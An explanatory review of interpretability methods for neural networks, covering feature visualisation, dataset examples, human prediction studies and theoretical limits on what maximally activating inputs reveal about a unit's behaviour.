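# Limits of interpretability methods for tracing decisions and training choices in neural networks

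## What explaining a neural network can mean

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. People write the outline of the calculation, but an automatic procedure called training finds the numbers that determine what it does by adjusting them over many examples. A large language model can contain hundreds of billions of these numbers. Developers therefore design the training process, but they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

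Interpretability research tries to supply the missing understanding. Its best-known results are pictures and short descriptions of what some part of a network responds to, such as curves or the heads of dogs. These are useful, but they don't explain how the part contributed to any particular decision or why training built the network that way. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. Knowing what a part responds to is a first step towards that standard but does not meet it.

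### Units, weights and training

The basic element of a network is the unit, which many authors call a neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. In many networks this function is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. For a unit with two inputs x1 and x2, weights w1 and w2, and a constant b, the activation is

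h = max(0, w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b).

A high value on an input raises the unit's activation if that input's weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

Units sit in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones. In an image network, a unit usually means a channel, a detector that the network applies at every position in the picture. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. It has two main kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neurons" for the hidden units of the MLP layers, as does most work on language models.

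Training usually starts from random weights. The developers pick a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. A language model's loss is high, for example, when the model gave a low probability to the actual next token. In gradient descent, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network, computes the loss, works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines backpropagation as the algorithm that carries out gradient descent in neural networks, and the learning rate as the multiplier that controls how far the weights move at each step. The cycle repeats a great many times, and developers often save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed,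 while the activations change with every input.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, compares a neural network's weights to a compiled computer program and its activations to the program's variables. A reader cannot understand a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, and that depends on how the rest of the program uses them. The comparison suggests a problem with describing a network's parts one at a time.

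A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, by one unit or by a combination of units. The definition includes combinations because units and properties do not always match one to one. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Olah concedes that "feature" is hard to define. If a feature must be a property that people can put into words, the definition excludes anything a network has learned that people have no concept for. If any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car".

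A circuit is a set of units or features, and the connections between them, that researchers propose as the cause of a behaviour, a hypothesis that still has to be tested. For instance, Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 builds a car detector from detectors for wheels and windows.

### Changing the input, the internals or the training run

Image networks sometimes recognise a fish partly by the fingers of the person holding it, an example that Sharkey and colleagues take from earlier research. Suppose an investigator trying to explain one such case finds a unit that seems to respond to fingers. The investigator can test this by comparing photographs with and without fingers, or by using feature visualisation, which optimises an image to make the unit as active as possible. If the activation rises and falls with the fingers, the investigator has learned what the unit responds to.

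The investigator still doesn't know whether the unit contributed to the answer "fish". A network can contain a reliable finger detector that affects the output only when the network classifies gloves. To find out, the investigator has to change the network's internals, for example by setting the unit's activation to zero on this photograph and checking whether the probability of "fish" drops. If it does, the investigator then traces the connections between the unit and the output, because the unit may act through dozens of others. If this succeeds, it identifies the chain of connections that produced this output.

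Another question is why the network connects fingers with fish at all. The obvious guess is that many of the training photographs showed anglers holding their catch. Trying new photographs or changing activations can't confirm this, because neither alters the trained weights. The direct test is to remove those photographs, retrain the network, and see whether the connection still forms. A full retraining can take as much compute as the original training, whereas trying a new input or activation takes only one more pass through the network.

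*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) divides methods in nearly the same way, by whether they attribute an output to parts of the input, components of the model or training data. It argues that the methods differ more in perspective than in technique. In each case researchers perturb something and measure how the output changes, or approximate that measurement with gradients or a simpler model. The scheme does not fit the fish case exactly. Its input methods explain the network's final output, while the question about the finger unit concerns an activation in the middle of the network. Training data is also only one of the things developers decide before training, and the network's architecture and loss can matter just as much.

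The usual standards for an explanation are strict about the steps between input and output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count an explanation as causal-mechanistic only if it identifies the causal process from end to end, so a correlation between a unit and an output is not enough. For a language model, this means explaining why it assigned the probabilities it did to the possible next tokens. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), treats good scientific explanations as answers to "why" questions. That is reasonable, but the same "why" question can ask for different things. Someone who asks why a network output "fish" may want to know which connections produced that output, or how photographs of anglers in the training data led the network to learn it.

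Good studies of single units combine several kinds of evidence. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain units in InceptionV1 detect curves. Four vary the input, using optimised images, real photographs, artificial drawings of curves, and photographs rotated in small steps. The other three concern connections. The researchers read the weights that build the detectors, looked at which later units use them, and set weights by hand to see whether a detector built from their account would behave like the original. All seven arguments concern the finished network, so although they make a strong case that the units detect curves, they do not explain why training produced those units.

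### Two networks with the same units

A small made-up example shows how different these questions can be. Networks A and B each receive two inputs, x1 and x2, which are either 0 or 1. Both networks have the same two units. Unit h1 detects x1, so its activation is 1 when x1 is 1 and 0 otherwise, and unit h2 detects x2 in the same way. The networks differ only in the last step, where A outputs h1 + h2 and B outputs h1 − h2.

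| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

On the input (1, 1), A gives 2 and B gives 0, even though every unit has the same, completely accurate description in both networks. Feature visualisation would return the same image for h2 in both, because a unit's activation depends on the weights that lead into it, not on those that lead out. Changing the internals does distinguish the networks. Setting h2 to zero on the same input lowers A's output from 2 to 1 and raises B's from 0 to 1, which shows that h2 raises the output in A and lowers it in B.

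The descriptions were incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues hold that an account of a component should preferably cover both what causes it to activate and what happens afterwards. By that standard, h2 "detects x2 and raises the output" in network A and "detects x2 and lowers the output" in network B, which resolves the puzzle. Adding the effect is easy here only because h2 has a single connection to the output. In a deep network, a unit's effects run through many later units, some of which cancel each other and some of which matter only for certain inputs. Describing what happens after the unit activates then means tracing the chain.

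Suppose an investigator who knows all about network B asks where its minus sign came from. Let v be the weight from h2 to the output, and let the loss be the squared difference between the output and a target. Suppose v starts at 0 and training includes the input (0, 1) with a target of −1. The output is 0, which is too high by 1, so the slope of the loss with respect to v is 2 × 1 × h2 = 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves v from 0 to −0.2. Further steps move it towards −1, producing network B. In this history, one training label explains the sign, because a target of +1 would have moved v to +0.2 and then towards +1, producing network A.

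B could also have come about differently. Suppose v started at −1 by chance and x2 was 0 in every training example. Then h2 was always 0, so the slope was always 0 and gradient descent never changed v. The final weights, the circuit and the result of every possible test on the finished network are the same as before. But the explanation is different, because changing a label would have altered the outcome in the first history, whereas here only a different random start would have. Checkpoints would distinguish the two histories, since v moves from 0 to −1 in the first and stays at −1 in the second.

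Real networks are messier than this. Two separately trained networks rarely contain identical units, and few behaviours depend on a single weight. But this messiness is no reason to expect that a description of a network's units will reveal its connections, or that its connections will reveal its training history.

### What a training choice caused and why developers made it

A training choice is a developer's decision about the data, architecture, objective, optimiser, settings or random seed. The objective is what training rewards or penalises, the optimiser is the particular version of gradient descent, and the seed fixes the random numbers. Developers debate some of these decisions for months, while others, such as the seed, are often arbitrary. Even an arbitrary choice can have effects, as network B shows.

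Asking "why" about a training choice is ambiguous too. It can mean asking what the choice caused in the model, which experiments on training can show, or why the developers made it, which is a fact about people. Biologists have long made a similar distinction. *Concept 1*, an introduction to the study of machine behaviour from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, adapts Niko Tinbergen's four questions about animals. It distinguishes the mechanism behind a machine's behaviour, the development that shaped it, the machine's function, and a longer history that includes past human decisions.

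A training choice can have odd effects that have little to do with the reason for making it. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's language models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and did so more often as new versions appeared. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward introduced to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, one of the styles that ChatGPT users could select. When staff compared answers to the same problems, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also grew, at nearly the same relative rate, in training samples without the Nerdy instructions.

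The developers wanted a playful mentor, but the model developed a habit of mentioning goblins. Examining its weights could not have revealed that this was an accident. OpenAI staff found the cause in training outputs and reward scores rather than by studying units and connections, so their account links a training choice to a behaviour without describing the circuit in between. The causal evidence is good but not conclusive. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but it did not report a run that changed only the reward, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the habit the reward alone produced.

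An unintended effect can also be welcome. Cammarata (2026) retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture and reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the share of easily interpretable units in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%, with no change in model size or training data. Engineers had devised those improvements to help deep layers learn. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and judgements about what counts as interpretable vary, but if the result holds, anyone who inferred the engineers' purpose from this effect would be wrong.

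An investigator who wants to know the developers' reasons therefore needs records such as design documents, messages and minutes. *Annex XI* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, now requires some of these records. Providers of general-purpose models must document their key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made". Such a document is evidence of what the developers believed they were doing, which in the goblin case was rewarding playfulness. Few people will read it, because under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53*, providers give the documentation to the authorities on request, and the authorities must keep it confidential. The article also exempts freely licensed models whose weights and architecture are public, unless they pose systemic risks. These provisions therefore don't require developers to record their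 reasons for many of the models that outside researchers can examine most freely.

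## How feature visualisation works and what people learn from it

Feature visualisation optimises an input to make a unit as active as possible, so many researchers call it activation maximisation. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009. It became popular after Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published *Feature Visualization* (2017), which included images for every channel in InceptionV1.

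### Optimising an image

Feature visualisation uses gradients, as training does, but it keeps the weights fixed and changes an image's pixels to raise one unit's activation. An investigator picks a unit, fills an image with random noise and runs it through the network. Backpropagation then calculates whether slightly increasing each pixel's value would raise or lower the activation. The computer adjusts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats the process with the new image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps per image.

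This procedure alone produces unreadable noise, so researchers usually subtract a penalty for unnatural images. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the goal in essentially this form:

x* = the image x that maximises a(x) − λR(x).

Here a(x) is the unit's activation on the image, R(x) is the penalty, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

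An image with only two pixels shows what the penalty does. Each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the unit's activation is 2·x1 − x2 whenever that is positive, so it detects a bright pixel beside a dark one. On the image (0.5, 0.5) the activation is 0.5. The gradient is (2, −1), so a step of size 0.1 moves the image to (0.7, 0.4) and raises the activation to 1. Further steps end at (1, 0), the sharpest possible edge, with an activation of 2. Adding the smoothness penalty R = (x1 − x2)² with λ = 1 changes the best image to (1, 0.5), where the activation is only 1.5. The penalty has turned the black pixel grey although the unit has not changed, and a viewer can't tell this from the picture alone.

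The investigator must also choose whether to maximise a detector at one position, a whole channel averaged over the picture, or the score for an output class such as "white shark". For classes, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better pictures from the raw score (the logit) than from the final probability. The easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely, which reveals little about the features the network associates with a shark.

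### How the constraints shape the picture

The noise that appears without constraints does activate the unit, often very strongly. It resembles adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. It seems to come partly from layers that skip or pool positions in the image, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Every remedy makes some images harder to reach than others, and so affects what the investigator sees.

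The simplest way to remove noise is to make the image smoother. The optimiser can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step, but both methods also weaken real edges. A filter that blurs flat areas more than edges reduces this problem.

Another way to reduce noise is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after small movements get stronger. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, with a second shift of up to 8, and rotated them by up to 5 degrees. This works well, but it probably also underplays anything that a unit detects only at an exact position or angle.

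Their main technical contribution was to change how the computer describes the image. A Fourier parameterisation represents it as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and the optimiser adjusts the waves instead of the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

where z holds the wave coefficients, w scales up the coarse ones, and F⁻¹ converts the result back into pixels. The objective stays the same, but broad shapes now grow faster than fine detail. The three researchers could not tell whether this only speeds up the climb or also changes which of many possible peaks it reaches.

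The recipe stops working on deeper, more recent networks, where Fel and colleagues report that fine patterns eventually take over however many random transformations they add. Each wave that makes up an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Fel and colleagues' alternative, MACO, fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural photographs and optimises only the phases, which matter more for human recognition. The result always has a typical photograph's mix of coarse and fine detail, even if the unit responds to something untypical. They acknowledge that revealing a spurious feature may require images that depart from this mix. When they removed MACO's random crops and added noise, the class score rose from about 5 to 11.7 while the images became less natural, so the readable image is far from the one that most activates the target.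 *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which starts from a photograph instead of noise, found MACO too restrictive and kept the Fourier method for InceptionV1.

The most realistic pictures come from learned priors, where the optimiser searches only among images that a second network, trained to generate photographs, can produce. If the result shows a dog with crisp whiskers, the whiskers may come from the generator rather than from the unit under study. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2023 that feature visualisations can be misleading for other reasons too.

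### Photographs that activate the unit

The main alternative to optimisation is to search for dataset examples, the real inputs that activate a unit most strongly. The investigator runs the network on a large collection of photographs, records the unit's activation on each, and looks at the top few. These images are realistic, and the same search also finds photographs that activate the unit moderately, whereas optimisation normally produces only extreme examples.

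Dataset examples can be ambiguous because things occur together in photographs. Suppose a unit's top nine photographs all show a dog with a ball. The unit might respond to the dog, the ball, the grass or some combination, and the photographs don't show which. Optimisation can separate them because it adds only what raises the activation. If a ball is enough, optimisation won't add a dog, though a learned prior might. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert considered this the main reason to optimise images.

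A single optimised image can mislead. For one InceptionV1 unit, the basic method produced what looked like the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. The researchers then optimised several images at once and added a diversity term, which rewards the images for differing from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly detects fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The researchers could thus form a hypothesis from the optimised images and test it against the dataset examples, which is probably the best way to use the method. The diversity term can add irrelevant details to make the images differ, but it also helps to expose polysemantic units.

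Both methods need some adapting for vision transformers, a newer kind of image network that cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, extended optimisation to the intermediate layers of these networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that features in early layers often activate on only a few patches, sometimes just one. It is hard to tell what such a feature responds to when the dataset examples are whole photographs, so the researchers displayed the most active patches instead.

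### Can people predict what a unit will do?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to test whether these pictures help people predict the activations of units in the middle of a network. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine images that strongly activated an InceptionV1 unit and nine that activated it very weakly. These reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with the 2017 recipe. Participants then predicted which of two new photographs would activate the unit more, a choice they would get right 50% of the time by guessing.

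The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without references they were close to chance. The gap was larger in a second experiment with 23 participants, who were right 72% of the time with synthetic references and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

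People therefore learned something from the synthetic images, but they learned more from photographs. One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs, but Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that explanations are mainly supposed to cover natural inputs. A more serious limitation is that the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation. They usually differed in many ways, so a participant who mistook a ball detector for a dog detector could often still choose correctly. The experiment couldn't show whether optimised images help people separate the causes of a unit's activation from things that merely accompany those causes, as they are supposed to.

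In a follow-up study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reasoned that people who understand what causes an activation should be able to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square hiding a different part. One square sat where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. If the photograph showed a dog with a ball, for example, someone who knew that the unit responded to the ball and not the dog should choose the copy with the ball still visible.

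In the experiment, 323 crowdworkers each saw only one type of reference image. Two of the researchers also took the test as experts. The "blurred" references were photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers correct | Experts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Synthetic and photographs mixed | 67% | 68% |
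| Blurred photographs | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Every type of reference helped a little, and the synthetic images helped no more than the others. Simple rules that ignore the unit did almost as well. For example, always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave 63% accuracy. Accuracy was near chance or just above it for most units and much higher for a few. Squares of a fixed size cannot isolate every feature, so a finer intervention might reveal a benefit that this one missed. Still, the task tested the advantage that supporters had claimed for optimised images, and the researchers found no evidence of it.

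In this experiment, "causal understanding" means only knowing which part of a picture causes a unit to activate, not what the unit goes on to cause. A person could score 100% and still be unable to distinguish networks A and B from the earlier example.

Some of the disappointing results may be due to the 2017 method. Fel and colleagues ran a similar occlusion test with 174 participants, using output classes in three networks. MACO's images improved people's predictions, while images from the older method were not significantly better than none. The study had no group that saw photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO's images would help more than photographs.

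### Have larger vision models become easier to interpret?

Larger networks might be easier to interpret because they have more units, so each feature could have its own unit instead of sharing one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task on nine models, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to a model with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The study collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. With photographs as references, participants scored around 80% on all nine models, and slightly lower on the newest architectures than on InceptionV1. They scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images on every model.

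The same study found that even these scores overstate how well people understand the units. For two of the models, the researchers drew the test photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations rather than the very top. Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Participants had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most, but could say little about its behaviour on the far more common inputs that activate it a bit less.

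Human tests are too expensive to cover whole networks. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a model of how similar two images look to people. The resulting scores correlated with human scores at 0.80 across individual units. InceptionV1 ranked as the most interpretable of 835 models, which together had more than 70 million units tested. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5.

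Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, have since found a flaw in the two-photograph task. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the range, which should reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and 53.6% on a vision transformer, because they could sometimes rule out the wrong answer using the weakly activating references alone. This shortcut helps more with some models than with others, so raw scores don't compare models fairly. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer comes out ahead when each is measured against its new baseline. The flaw matters less for the comparison between photographs and synthetic images, because Borowski and colleagues found that photographs worked better even when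 participants saw no weakly activating references.

Colin and colleagues designed a test without this shortcut. Participants saw an optimised image, nine photographs and heatmaps of where a feature was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph or described it in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features. On a scale where 50 is chance, clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on images with class labels. They scored between 71 and 80 for four foundation models of similar size, which are general-purpose models trained without class labels. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, although this foundation model had the lowest click score.

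This study found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on standard tasks, but it included only six models and could easily have missed the moderate negative relationship found across 835 models. Neither result supports the hope that vision models become easier to understand as they improve.

### Why text is harder

An optimiser cannot change a word slightly, as it can a pixel's brightness. Language models convert each token into a list of numbers that an optimiser can adjust, but the adjusted numbers usually match no actual token. Replacing them with the nearest real token can lose much of the activation. Early workarounds had partial success on smaller models, according to *ContextBench* (2025), a set of tests for methods that search for activating text.

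Researchers studying language models therefore turned mainly to dataset examples. They run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages on which a unit is most active. A person or another language model then writes a short description of what the passages share. This approach also takes less computation, because one pass over the text covers thousands of units, while optimisation has to be run separately for each.

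Optimisation can nevertheless find things that a search would miss. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) start from random tokens and use the gradient only to pick out promising replacements. They try these in the model, keep the best and repeat. They replace the image penalty R(x) with a penalty on text to which a language model assigns low probability. They apply this penalty at several strengths at once, which produces prompts ranging from fluent to strongly activating.

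One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and to the Spanish "ejemplo". Optimisation showed that it also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple", and that "i.e. for example" activates it more than either phrase alone. Finding such triggers by searching existing text would require an enormous amount of it. But the method is unreliable. Across 60 runs from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, and many unrelated inputs also produce activations below about 5. An investigator who ran the optimisation only once might have missed the pattern.

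*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) reduces this dependence on luck by building several groups of promising prompts token by token, then improving them in parallel. The method consistently outperformed earlier ones on sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. A run for one feature takes about 80 seconds on one graphics processor, so 10,000 features would take more than nine days.

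Optimisation finds some strange prompts. The "example" neuron responds strongly to "example f.ie.", and Thompson and colleagues suspect that this string activates separate detectors for "example" and "i.e." at the same time. If so, the string is a useful clue to how the neuron works, although hardly anyone would type it.

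## Whether feature visualisations reflect ordinary processing

An optimiser searches for the input that activates a unit most, whether or not anything like it occurs in ordinary data. The string "example f.ie." is a harmless case, since it combines two things that the neuron also responds to separately. But a unit may also respond to inputs unlike any in ordinary data, and if the optimiser finds one of these, the visualisation shows behaviour that never occurs in ordinary use.

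### When the maximum lies outside the data

Consider a unit with two inputs and the activation

u(x) = ReLU(x1) + 5·ReLU(x2 − 1).

Suppose x2 never rises above 1 in natural inputs. The second term is then always zero for those inputs, so the activation equals x1 whenever x1 is positive, and x2 has no effect. An investigator who doesn't know this searches for the most activating input of length 2 or less. Once x2 passes 1, increasing it raises the activation five times as much as increasing x1 by the same amount, so the best input points in the direction (1, 5) and is about (0.39, 1.96).

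| Input (x1, x2) | Can it occur naturally? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Yes | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Yes | 1 |
| (2, 0) | Yes | 2 |
| (0, 1.4) | No | 2 |
| (0.39, 1.96) | No | about 5.2 |

The picture therefore shows mostly x2, to which the unit never responds in practice. The result also depends on the starting point. From (0.5, 0.5) the gradient is (1, 0), so the optimiser raises only x1 and settles at (2, 0), which describes the unit's ordinary behaviour well. From (0.5, 1.2) it reaches the misleading maximum, which activates the unit more strongly, so an investigator who tries both starting points and keeps the stronger result will choose the misleading one.

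Optimised images often produce stronger responses than any photograph does. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied feature visualisation to a model that predicts brain responses. The predicted response to an image optimised for the brain's face area was about four times as high as the response to a portrait photograph. The paper cautions that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

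Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimiser as soon as it reached an activation that photographs also reach. The images looked no more natural, had less colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. A possible reason is that different inputs can produce the same activation in different ways. In the table, the input (0, 1.4) has the same activation as (2, 0) but gets all of it from x2.

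### Comparing activations layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether InceptionV1 processes feature visualisations the way it processes photographs. They reasoned that if a visualisation of the class "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do. They tested output units because each one corresponds to a known class.

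The researchers picked 10 of the network's 1,000 classes at random and made 10 visualisations of each with the 2017 method. They compared these with photographs from ImageNet, the collection the network was trained on, leaving out any it misclassified. Each picture produces a list of activations at each layer, with 802,816 in the largest. They measured the similarity of two pictures at a layer by the Spearman correlation between their lists, which compares the activations' ranks rather than their values. It is 1 if both lists rank the units in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and a full comparison across all classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they used a sample of pairs.

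For each layer they calculated three averages: the similarity between photographs of the same class (r_same), between photographs of different classes (r_diff), and between visualisations and photographs of the same class (r_vis). They then rescaled the result:

score = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

The score is 1 if a visualisation resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do. If photographs of the class had a correlation of 0.30 with one another and 0.20 with photographs of another class, and the visualisation had a correlation of 0.22 with photographs of its class, the score would be 0.2.

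The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

The rise at the end is expected, because the optimiser was working directly on the output unit. Low scores in the earliest layers don't matter much, because those layers detect edges and textures, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation could differ from photographs there. Low scores in the middle layers matter more. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had described some of these layers as responding to parts of objects and other complex concepts, so a good visualisation of a cat should have activated them much as a photograph of a cat does. In many of the middle layers, a cat visualisation was no closer to cat photographs than a photograph of a pizza would be.

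To test whether any unusual picture would score badly, the researchers recalculated the two photographic averages with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs on which standard networks lose 10–15% of their accuracy, and with NINCO, which contains only objects from outside ImageNet's classes. Photographs of the same class in these sets still resembled one another far more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. A moderate change in the data therefore doesn't explain the result. The researchers allow that visualisations may be much stranger than either set, but images that unlike photographs would still be a poor guide to how the network handles photographs.

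A better objection is that the test counts every activation in a layer, including those that have no effect on the class score. Photographs of cats often include sofas or lawns, so a visualisation without them would be rated less similar even if it activated the cat detectors perfectly. Low correlations are good evidence that visualisations and photographs put the network into different states, but finding out which activations produced the output requires changing them. The test also covered the output units of only one network.

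A high score also does not prove that a visualisation is right. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a meadow would score highly but still mislead people about the unit.

Anyone who controls the network can make its visualisations reflect ordinary processing even less. The same researchers altered InceptionV1 so that its visualisations showed arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

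### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues prove limits on feature visualisation that a better optimiser would not remove, because they hold even if the investigator has the exact inputs that activate a unit most and least, together with both activations. They ask whether this information is enough to predict the unit's activation on a new input exactly, to predict it within a chosen error, or at least to tell whether it will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

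Take two units, P and Q, with a single input x between 0 and 1:

P(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and Q(x) = min(1, 2x).

P and Q both give 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so an investigator who knows only these extremes cannot tell them apart. (Each function is flat near one of its extremes, so several inputs tie for that value, but a very slight slope would remove the ties and change almost nothing else.) At x = 0.5, P gives 0 and Q gives 1. The investigator must make the same prediction for both, so the prediction will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Always guessing 0.5, whatever the input, would never be wrong by more than that.

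The main theorem generalises this example. For any function of a given type, and any method of predicting its outputs from its extremes, there is another function of that type with the same extremes for which the predictions fail. The investigator therefore can't guarantee anything better than the halfway guess. Stronger assumptions about the unit improve this guarantee surprisingly little.

| What the investigator knows about the unit | What the extremes guarantee |
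|---|---|
| Nothing | No useful prediction |
| It belongs to a neural network, even a trained one | No useful prediction |
| It consists of straight pieces, or it only rises or only falls | No useful prediction |
| It is convex, so it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points | The possible error may shrink to a quarter of the range, but no further |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | Whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, if the limit is low enough |
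| It is a straight-line function of several inputs | No useful prediction in general |
| It is a straight-line function of one input, or constant | Exact prediction |

Once even a straight-line function has two inputs, knowing its lowest and highest points no longer determines its other values. The functions x1 and 1 − x2 both equal 0 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 0), yet at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. This problem depends on keeping each input between fixed limits. If the investigator instead limits the overall length of the input, as in the earlier example, the input that maximises a straight-line function points in the direction of its weights and so reveals them. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could solve the problem in this case.

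A general network does not meet the conditions because it can compute too many different functions. Networks built from ReLUs compute piecewise linear functions, and a large enough network can represent any such function. These include P, which is a single ReLU, and Q, which is 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x). Knowing that the network has been trained does not rule out either one, because each would be the best possible fit to some dataset.

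### How much the theorems rule out

These are worst-case results. They show that a visualisation alone can't guarantee that it isn't misleading, but they don't show that every visualisation misleads. They also measure the error on the worst-predicted input, which might never come up. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could easily produce. How often training does produce them is an open question.

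The experiments in which people predicted activations better than chance are compatible with the theorems, because people's guesses may suit the units that real networks happen to learn. But an observer looking at a visualisation cannot know in advance whether such guesses suit that unit.

The observer can find out by looking at more data. The photographs that activate a unit most would automatically pass the layer-by-layer test because they are photographs, but the theorems also apply to them. Two units can share their top ten photographs and respond differently to every other input. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) therefore evaluates a description of a unit by how well it correlates with the unit's activations across all inputs. A description based on x2 would fail this test for the unit in the first example.

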